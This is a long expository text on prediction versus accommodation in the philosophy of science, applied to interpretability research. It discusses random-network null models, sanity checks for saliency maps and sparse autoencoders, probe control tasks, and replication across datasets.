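Other philosophers treat a successful prediction as evidence about the method that produced the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment that Patrick Maher published in 1988. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, then recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person predicts the same hundred outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most people would trust the second person's prediction about the hundredth toss much more.

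Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method for predicting tosses. We can assume for simplicity that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. A guesser would get 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we initially put the odds against anyone having a reliable method at a billion to one, we should now be nearly certain that this person has one. The person who watched the tosses could have recited them with or without such a method, so reciting them doesn't change the odds that this person has one.

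In 2001 Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people continue the pattern for the hundredth. We now trust them about equally, although one predicted the 99 tosses and the other accommodated them. Lange concludes that the original example is about arbitrary conjunctions, which are sets of claims where evidence for one is no evidence for the others, such as "the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number". A disorderly list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction until someone predicts 99 of them and convinces us that something ties the list together. An alternating list already looks unified, so predicting it makes little difference to our trust.

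Lange thinks that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions, and the angry-user researcher could easily end up with one. Suppose the researcher fits one direction to angry messages in English, another to French ones and another to sarcastic ones, and reports that the model "represents anger" with all three. The English direction's success on English messages is then no reason to trust the French direction.

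Roger White (2003) compares the theorist to an archer who may or may not have good aim. He says we should explain how the theorist came to choose a theory that fits the facts. Either the theorist designed it to fit, or the theorist's way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. The fit is evidence of good aim if we can rule out design, but not if the theorist designed the theory to fit. White rejects a popular argument for prediction, which holds that only a theory's truth can explain why it fits facts it wasn't built to fit, whereas an accommodated fit is explained by how the theory was built. That argument treats "someone built it to fit" and "it is true" as rival explanations, although both can hold at once.

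White also thinks this advantage would remain for someone who had seen all the evidence, because nobody can fully check how reliable our instruments and our rules for weighing evidence are. He goes further than Hitchcock and Sober, who think the history stops mattering once we have the scores.

Peter Lipton worried about fudging, which means making strained adjustments to get a theory to fit. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Lipton argued that other scientists can miss this kind of strain because support for a theory is "translucent, not transparent". They judge it imperfectly, so it is useful for them to know that the author was trying to fit a particular fact. Syrjänen objects that Lipton gives no evidence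 that fudging fools scientists in practice. It is at least easy to imagine this happening when researchers name directions. A researcher whose "anger" direction responds to sad messages can rename it "distress", and a reader who never saw the first name would find the second natural.

### Doubts about the advantage of prediction

Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, challenges the inference from Penny's success to her careful method. Lee splits the argument into two likelihood inequalities, claims that something is more probable on one hypothesis than on another. Lee argues that we have no good reason to believe the second inequality, and also finds that the argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation.

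Apart from Lee's objection, any argument of this kind depends on how badly an overfitted theory would have done on the withheld data. If the points in D2 lie well outside the range of D1, a curve that bends to fit every error in D1 will probably miss them by a wide margin. If they are scattered among the points of D1 and the errors are small, the same curve may come fairly close. In that case, Penny's success is little evidence that she was careful.

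Syrjänen rejects the general preference for novel predictions. Syrjänen's dissertation grants that scientists who accommodate data sometimes overfit, fudge or hunt for correlations, but argues that novel prediction has problems of its own, and that the difference between prediction and accommodation either disappears or can be explained by more basic principles of evidence. When prediction does have an advantage, it is modest, and scientists can often do better by accommodating more data.

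Syrjänen also disputes the idea that a theory with successful novel predictions is probably true. When many theorists compete over long periods and only the successful theories survive, some false theories will have made impressive predictions. This is Mayo's problem of hunting, spread over many teams instead of one researcher, and it applies fairly strongly to interpretability, where trying a new probe takes an afternoon. Syrjänen recommends openness about methods, repeated tests and more data, and wants to judge theories by criteria such as how specific their implications are and how much they cover.

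This weakens Hitchcock and Sober's argument less than it might seem to, because they never claimed that prediction is better in general, and they agree that more data is better for anyone who can guard against overfitting. Syrjänen's lucky teams are a reason to repeat a successful prediction, not to go back to grading probes on their training messages.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction because it protects against fraud. Scientists who publish a hypothesis before collecting the data to test it have a motive to manipulate or invent data that fit. Nobody could have manipulated data to fit a hypothesis that did not exist yet. So when we learn that a hypothesis was built around existing data, we should be slightly more confident that the data are accurate, and therefore that the hypothesis is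 true. Dellsén's example is climate science, where researchers tune their models to existing records. Even a determined sceptic can't reasonably claim that someone faked those records to support the models.

Dellsén thinks prediction can have advantages too, and that a scientific community does best with some people who predict and others who accommodate. The same mechanism can operate without dishonesty. Suppose the angry-user researcher personally labels the 100 further messages and can see the probe's scores while labeling. The researcher will tend to give borderline messages the label that agrees with the probe, so the labels aren't trustworthy even though the messages are new. The researcher would do better to use labels that someone else made earlier for another purpose.

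The paper also notes a limit on Maher's argument. If we knew that a hypothesis came from a random process, its successful predictions would not be a sign of a reliable method. In interpretability the method is usually public, and readers often know of a reason to doubt it, for instance that it returns a finding even for a network with random weights. One correct prediction from such a tool should impress us less than one from a tool we know nothing about.

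### Is a held-out message a novel fact?

Machine learning researchers mostly guard against overfitting by training on one part of their data and scoring on the rest, the held-out set. The researcher has all of Annie's data but chooses to act like Penny. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the 400 messages into ten blocks and, for each block, trains a probe on the other nine and scores it on that one. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure does on new messages, without counting parameters. The researcher can then train a final probe on all 400, as a careful Annie would.

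Nobody used the held-out messages to set the weights, so they look use-novel. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that this isn't enough. They borrow from White the idea that a theorist selects a theory from a library shelf. Training similarly selects one setting of a network's weights from all those its design permits. A correct output for an input is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

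Pizzochero and Ratti hold that training selects for patterns rather than individual inputs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they define a pattern as a regularity that lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. So if a new input shows only patterns that were in the training data, training selected the network to get that input right, even though the network had never processed it.

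They illustrate this with an experiment on images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. They trained a network from scratch to judge whether a small patch of tissue contained cancer that had spread, using up to 32,000 patches, all from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over five training runs, the AUC was 0.98 on two Radboud slides held out of training and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, whose staff prepared and stained their slides differently.

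Pizzochero and Ratti consider the correct answers behind the 0.98 figure pure accommodations, or practically so, even though it looks like the better result. The held-out slides have the same staining as the training slides, so a network that relied on Radboud's staining would have done just as well on them. The correct answers on the other hospital's patches are a mixture of accommodation and prediction. Those patches show the same signs of cancer as the training data but have different staining, and the network still got most of them right. A pure prediction would need an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and then the network could only be right by luck.

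To place answers between these extremes, they define a prediction score. The network encodes each patch as a list of numbers, which they rescale to a vector of length 1. The prediction score of a new patch is its average distance from the k nearest training patches, divided by √2, where k is now the number of neighbours. A score of 0 means that the new patch coincides with familiar ones, and a score of 1 means that it is as far from them as it can be. With k set to 10, correct answers on the other hospital's patches had a median score of 0.11, and 90% scored below 0.21. Wrong answers had a median of 0.19. The network also became less confident as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at k = 100. So the answers most like predictions, those on patches furthest from the training data, were the most likely to be wrong.

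Pizzochero and Ratti found similarly low scores in ESM-2, a much larger model that Meta trained on protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a curated database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ends, and hid 15 percent of the amino acids in each. The 5,583 amino acids that the model filled in correctly had a median prediction score of 0.17, again with k at 10. They conclude that most successful outputs of machine learning models lean strongly towards accommodation.

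Pizzochero and Ratti argue that Einstein's theory did more than accommodate older data, although it too got starlight right because of regularities in gravity that were already present in that data. Their reason is that Einstein worked under principles that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and these determined part of what the theory implied about starlight. The constraints on a neural network are generic, so nearly everything it gets right about a new input comes from its training data.

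The prediction score is weaker evidence for Pizzochero and Ratti's view than the comparison of hospitals. The distances used in the score come from the network under test, and a network that has learned to ignore staining will put a purple patch right next to a pink one. Correct answers had a median score of 0.10 at both hospitals when k was 1, and 0.18 at one and 0.19 at the other when k was 1,000. Pizzochero and Ratti take these scores as a further sign of accommodation, but they could equally mean that the network had found what the two hospitals have in common. In that case, a low score does not show that the test was easy.

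Their argument is compatible with Hitchcock and Sober's, despite the different vocabulary. Penny and Annie are competing to predict more data from the same source, and held-out Radboud slides are a proper test of that. An AUC of 0.98 shows that the network had not seriously overfitted the noise in its training patches. But Radboud's staining is a stable pattern on every slide from that hospital rather than noise, so no quantity of held-out Radboud tissue could reveal that a network depended on it. A held-out set is therefore only weakly novel, because its new items repeat the patterns in the training data.

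A probe is a small machine learning model, so all this applies to it. The 95 correct answers out of 100 rule out the worry about kettles, or at least show that such accidents do little harm. But they don't show whether the probe responds to anger or to refunds, and another 10,000 messages from the same logs wouldn't either. To find out, the researcher needs the equivalent of a second hospital, such as complaints to an airline whose angriest customers write about missed connections and want an apology more than their money back.

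Pizzochero and Ratti think a network can be well supported. They count success when the data source changes as good evidence that the network has found the intended pattern, even if philosophers would still class most of that success as accommodation.

### How much fresh data a tool needs

The better outsiders can measure a tool's flexibility, the less they need to know about its history. For the probe with 11 parameters, any reader can calculate the Akaike score or rerun the cross-validation if the researcher publishes the messages, the ten summary numbers and the rule that produced them. Whether the researcher had read the messages beforehand then makes no difference to overfitting. The full probe with 4,001 parameters is harder to assess by counting parameters, but readers can still cross-validate the entire procedure, provided the researcher reports every step that used the labels.

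Anyone can run an SAE on new text and measure how well it rebuilds the activations, so overfitting at that stage is easy to detect. But the labeller picks a description from practically everything one can say in English, and that choice has no k to subtract. A label's fit to the texts that suggested it is therefore very weak evidence for the label. Scoring the label on other texts is a better test, particularly if they are of a different kind, such as private letters when the labeller worked from news articles.

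The freedom of the researchers themselves is even harder to measure. They choose the layer, the prompts and which of 34 million units to write about. A reader of the finished paper is like someone judging Penny and Annie without seeing their curves, so it is reasonable to ask for successful predictions on data that the researchers did not have. The extreme case is an unrestricted alignment map, which matches a network's activations to a proposed algorithm and is flexible enough to make almost any network and algorithm match. Researchers who use one should expect a good fit to the data they already have whether or not their claim is true. To test the claim, they would have to fix the map first, and then let someone with no stake in the result collect and label inputs from a different source.

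## Control experiments: running the tool where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis divided the brain into many small blocks and tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. This is Mayo's problem of the twenty unrelated factors on a much larger scale.

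*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. They reduced the activations at each layer to a set of summary numbers and checked which correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations passed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The probe mentioned earlier, which predicted sentiment somewhat better than guessing, used the same random network.

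The correlations are the same kind of error as the salmon result, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about which words went in, and words like "wonderful" are more common in good reviews. So the probe really can beat guessing, and no correction will change that. To find out whether BERT learned anything about sentiment, we need to compare the trained network with one that learned nothing about it.

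A null model is a system built to lack the thing a researcher claims to have found. If the tool returns much the same finding for the null model, the finding is poor evidence for the claim. Under Mayo's severity requirement, researchers must consider how probable a result would be if the claim were false. In most sciences they have to work this out indirectly because they can't build a system in which the claim is false, but interpretability researchers often can, with few resources.

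### Ranking the trained network among random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The researcher first chooses a statistic that measures how good a finding is, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out messages or how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. The researcher computes this statistic for the trained network, then builds B null models, runs the same analysis on each, and computes the statistic again every time. The p-value is

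p = (1 + number of null models that match or beat the trained network) / (B + 1)

In the angry-user example, the researcher could make 99 copies of the chatbot with random weights. For each copy, the researcher records layer 12 activations for the same 400 messages, trains a new probe, and scores it on the same 100 further messages. The probe on the trained network scored 95. If no random copy reaches 95, then p = (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01. If six copies reach 95 or more, then p = 7/100 = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test compares the trained network with random networks rather than with coin tossing, which would almost never get 95 out of 100.

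Adding one counts the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the statistic, the trained network would be one more draw from the same source as the 99 copies. Ignoring ties, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in a hundred. The same reasoning holds for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 null models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

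The test can also account for a search over many options, provided the researcher repeats the search on every null model. If the researcher tried all 32 layers of the trained network and reported the best score, the score for each null model should also be the best across its 32 layers. Each null model then has as many chances to score high by luck as the trained network had.

A small difference can still produce a low p-value. If the random copies all score 93 or 94, the trained network's 95 gives p = 0.01, but training has added only a point or two. The researcher should report this difference along with p.

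The salmon paper applies the test to a larger version of the film-review experiment, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Anyone who had compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a strong result at every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment from training, since the gap between the trained network and the random copies grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant.

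### What each null model isolates

Randomising the weights is only one way to build a null model, and what a finding shows by passing the control depends on which null model is used. Randomising every weight removes everything the network learned but keeps its architecture and input text. A finding that is stronger in the trained network than in this null model depends on training in some way.

A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers) and randomise only the layers above. The trained embeddings may already contain much of what a probe finds. If the fully trained network beats this control, the later layers added something. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters.

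One control keeps the network unchanged and shuffles the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the 200 "angry" and 200 "calm" labels, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times, as in a standard permutation test. If the probe trained on the real labels performs better than the probes trained on shuffled ones, the activations carry some information related to the labels, but an untrained network's activations might too.

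Randomly rotating the activations is a good control for claims about individual neurons. The rotation keeps all the distances and angles between activations, so a linear probe would do about as well afterwards, and the researcher's anger direction could still be found. But each number in a rotated activation is a mixture of the original ones. If someone claims that neuron 1,204 stands for anger, and equally good "anger neurons" turn up after rotation, there is nothing special about neuron 1,204.

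Checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, help show when in training a finding first appears. If the anger direction works equally well in a checkpoint that can barely form a sentence, it probably doesn't depend on anything sophisticated that the model learned later.

Several of these controls need no retraining and at most one more pass of the text through the network, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

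### Saliency maps that stay the same

Researchers used random networks as controls well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In the best-known early case, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods for highlighting the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They randomised the weights of a trained classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and drew new maps for the same picture after each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones.

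The plain gradient map shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's score for a class. It changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. But two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map however many layers had random weights. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Other methods were in between. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. That method multiplies a gradient by the picture itself, so the picture shows through even when the gradient is noise.

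Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise images with shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but the Guided Backprop map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. The maps that failed the tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no network. Someone who sees a bird's outline in such a map will naturally think the network relied on the bird.

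Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the earlier results were partly due to the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map should highlight the digit for a trained network, and may reasonably do so for a random one. They built tasks where the right map was known and a random network should give a different one. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct answer. Guided Backprop now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. The plain gradient also passed.

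The two results are compatible. Guided Backprop maps can depend on what a network has learned, so Yona and Greenfeld are right that one failure doesn't rule out the method everywhere. But on ordinary photographs of single objects, people looking at the map couldn't tell whether the network had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld's paper also suggests that the check may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both methods passed on a suitable task.

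### Probes that memorise

Researchers worried that a probe might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. These random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag.

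A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A simpler, linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags but only 71.2 percent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which here is 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

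The scores above are all for sentences that the probes were not trained on, but this does not remove the problem, because most words in a new sentence also occur in the training sentences. Reducing the larger probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 did help. Its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, at 97.2 percent, while its accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6 percent.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). A likely reason is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a researcher who chose a layer by accuracy alone might pick the one that makes memorising easiest.

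The control task assumes that success on random tags must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which gets answers by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, and a network's activations usually contain that information. The network may therefore contribute to the score on random tags too, in which case the control task doesn't isolate what the probe learned by itself.

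### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no labels to memorise, so the doubt about them concerns the descriptions of their units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on four control versions of it. One control had Pythia's initial weights, from before training. Two others had random numbers of similar size in place of the trained weights, one with the embeddings also replaced and one with them left alone. The last kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so that the input had no consistent structure.

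For each SAE, they sampled 100 units and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what made each unit active. The same model then received the description and some texts with certain words marked, and judged whether the unit was active on those words. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

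The units in the random and trained networks were quite different. In the random networks, a typical unit was active on one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which made it easy to describe and score. One unit in the trained network was active on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, and some units that were active on many different tokens still matched their descriptions. In random networks most units were active on only one or a few tokens at every layer.

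The usual score was similar for trained and randomized networks, but a better statistic differed between them. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score for the descriptions is not evidence of learned concepts, because a list of common words would also score well. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE's encoder determines which units are active for a given activation. Its decoder gives each unit a direction and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active units. If an SAE is useful because it has learned the right units, fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values should make it useless.

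They built three baselines. In the frozen decoder, every unit's direction is random and fixed, while the encoder trains as usual. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each unit responds to, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They included this baseline because ordinary SAEs had reached most of their final accuracy early in training, while most of their directions were still close to where they started.

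They trained all of these on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first two were reconstruction and a score for written descriptions of units, similar to the one Heap and colleagues used. The third, sparse probing, measures how well a single unit can predict a concept, such as a person's profession, and guessing scores 0.5. The fourth, causal editing, measures whether swapping some units' values can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

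The best baseline scored 0.87 for descriptions against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of these, however. The results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Version | Reconstruction (share of variance) | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
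| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing but poorly at editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is only slightly above the 0.5 or so that an edit that changed nothing would get by failing completely on the target fact and succeeding completely on the others. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing, but it is also the least random of the three. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and nearly all pairs of directions in 2,304 dimensions are close to perpendicular, so the decoder still had considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.3,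 the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the extra room explains some of the baseline's success but probably not most of it.

"Nearly match" is a fair description of the best baselines, but the trained SAEs usually did better. Across both models, the different layers and all the baselines, they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing. On reconstruction they did better in all 30.

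Still, these are small leads for a method meant to find the right units. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing scores partly reflect the number of units. Among 73,728 units, one is likely to track almost any concept reasonably well by chance, just as some block of the salmon's brain was likely to track emotion.

They also ran the opposite kind of control, on data where they knew exactly what there was to find. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of units and the correct number to use at once, which researchers working with a real model don't know. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the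 features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 percent.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three almost none. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance. TopK did not keep its advantage on Gemma, where its random baselines were again competitive with the trained version. Artificial features that occur independently may be a poor guide to real ones, but the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

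### Is there really nothing to find?

One reply is that a random transformer receives real sentences and preserves much of their structure, whereas the dead salmon's brain had no activity related to the photographs. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and show that multiplying sparse data by a random matrix keeps its underlying structure. Language is already sparse, in that a word like "serendipitous" is rare. Passing such data through a small random network may even make it look sparser. An SAE that finds a unit for "papers" in a random transformer may therefore be describing that transformer correctly.

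This reply is right about many of the cases. The noise control supports it, since the scores collapsed once the input lost its structure. The part-of-speech experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also supports it. Probes on all of BERT's layers did better than always guessing the most common tag, but only those on the middle layers did better than probes on copies of the network with random weights. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words alone and is still present after they pass through random layers.

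But the reply supports only the weakest kind of claim, that the activations contain some information. Researchers usually study a language model to find out what it learned to do with the words it received, rather than to confirm that its activations reveal those words. The interesting quantity is then the difference between the trained network and the null.

This difference can be small even when it is certain. The salmon paper trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the 160-million-weight Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38 percent. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the normal variation between random networks. So the later layers did learn something about geography,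 but a large part of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

The difference between trained and random networks also depends on the subject. Heap and colleagues point to work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily sparse in a game record the way words are in text. A random network would then have less structure to pass on from its input. To show that a model has learned a concept, it makes sense to choose one that can't be read from individual words.

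### What a pass leaves open

When a finding beats a suitable null, the researcher can say that training mattered, but not that the finding describes the model correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomisation check to saliency maps from a new image classifier and finds that the maps change a great deal. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

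*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a null "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may all fit the trained network better than they fit random ones, and the test can't distinguish between them. Using methods that intervene on the network instead of probes doesn't necessarily help, since some of those methods can also produce explanations for random networks.

Even if the angry-user probe beats all 99 random copies of the chatbot, it may be detecting refunds instead of anger. A trained chatbot has probably learned more about refunds than a random network, so a refund direction would also beat the random copies, and p would be 0.01 either way. Running more random copies could lower p, but it wouldn't show whether the probe detects anger or refunds.

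## Replication: repeating the analysis with other data, seeds and units

In a replication test, the researcher leaves the network unchanged, varies something that isn't part of the claim, and checks whether the finding still holds. Trying the angry-user probe on an airline's complaints would be one example. The claim "this unit represents anger" includes nothing about which texts the researcher searched, which random numbers the tool started from, or how many units it was set to produce. People rarely think of these as free parameters, because nobody tunes them to improve a score. But if changing them changes the finding, the finding is partly a product of those choices.

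### One neuron, four text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded its final activation for each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They called each position in the list a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they took the ten sentences in a collection that gave it the highest values and looked for something the sentences had in common.

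In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were from people asking what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

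Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets but in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But both also saw a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

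Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences at the edge of a region in any given direction therefore tend to be close together and about the same topic. That topic may have nothing to do with what the direction means elsewhere.

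Some patterns held across collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7 percent expected by chance. The count did so in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share found in any single collection.

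Results for image classifiers can also change with the data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a tool that labels each neuron with the concept it responds to most, and ran it with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

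They also tried a tool that learns a direction for each concept, much as the anger probe does. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each direction found its concept well in its own collection. So the two collections don't yield a single "direction for rocks". This doesn't prove that either direction is wrong, since many directions can separate the same examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k ones.

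Both papers predate the popularity of SAEs for language models, but a newer case is very similar. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines apparent hierarchies among SAE units, in which a "child" unit is active only when its "parent" is. Some of these hierarchies appeared on German and French text. On the English web text used to train the SAE, the parents responded to foreign words such as "résumé", and the children were ordinary grammar units for words like "that" and "which". One child was active 2,129 times on the English text, and its parent was off for 2,115 of those. On German text the parent is on almost constantly, so the other units can hardly be active without it.

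### The angry direction among complaints

Suppose the researcher applies the direction from the 400 chatbot messages to 5,000 airline complaints. The twenty highest-scoring complaints are all in capital letters. In the original messages, nearly everyone who typed in capitals was angry, so the researcher never noticed the difference between a direction for anger and one for capital letters.

The direction may have tracked capitals all along. Or it may track anger, but because almost everyone who writes to complain is angry, anger may no longer separate the messages, and the top of the ranking may depend on anything else that moves the score a little. Reading the twenty highest-scoring complaints can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that ten sentences from Quora couldn't show what neuron 221 stood for.

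To test whether a probe detects anger or capital letters, a researcher can take angry and calm messages and type each one in both capitals and lower case. Suppose the average scores are 9 for angry messages in capitals, 7 for calm messages in capitals, 3 for angry messages in lower case and 1 for calm messages in lower case. Capitals then add 6 points regardless of mood, while anger adds only 2 regardless of typing. With a threshold of 5, the probe would have sorted the original messages almost perfectly as long as the angry customers typed in capitals and the calm ones didn't. If anger had added 6 points and capitals 2, the original accuracy could have been the same, but the claim that the probe detects anger would be much better supported.

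### Training an SAE on different text

Researchers need text both to train an SAE and to label its units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) studies the training text by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference.

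An SAE's units come in no particular order, so to compare them the researchers first paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other. They did this twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared units rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28 to 47 percent. An SAE can therefore perform about as well as the reference on its training loss with mostly different units.

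The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers chose activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, reconstruction got worse, but the written descriptions of units scored higher in 79 percent of comparisons. So a team could improve its description scores by changing the sample, without learning anything more about the language model.

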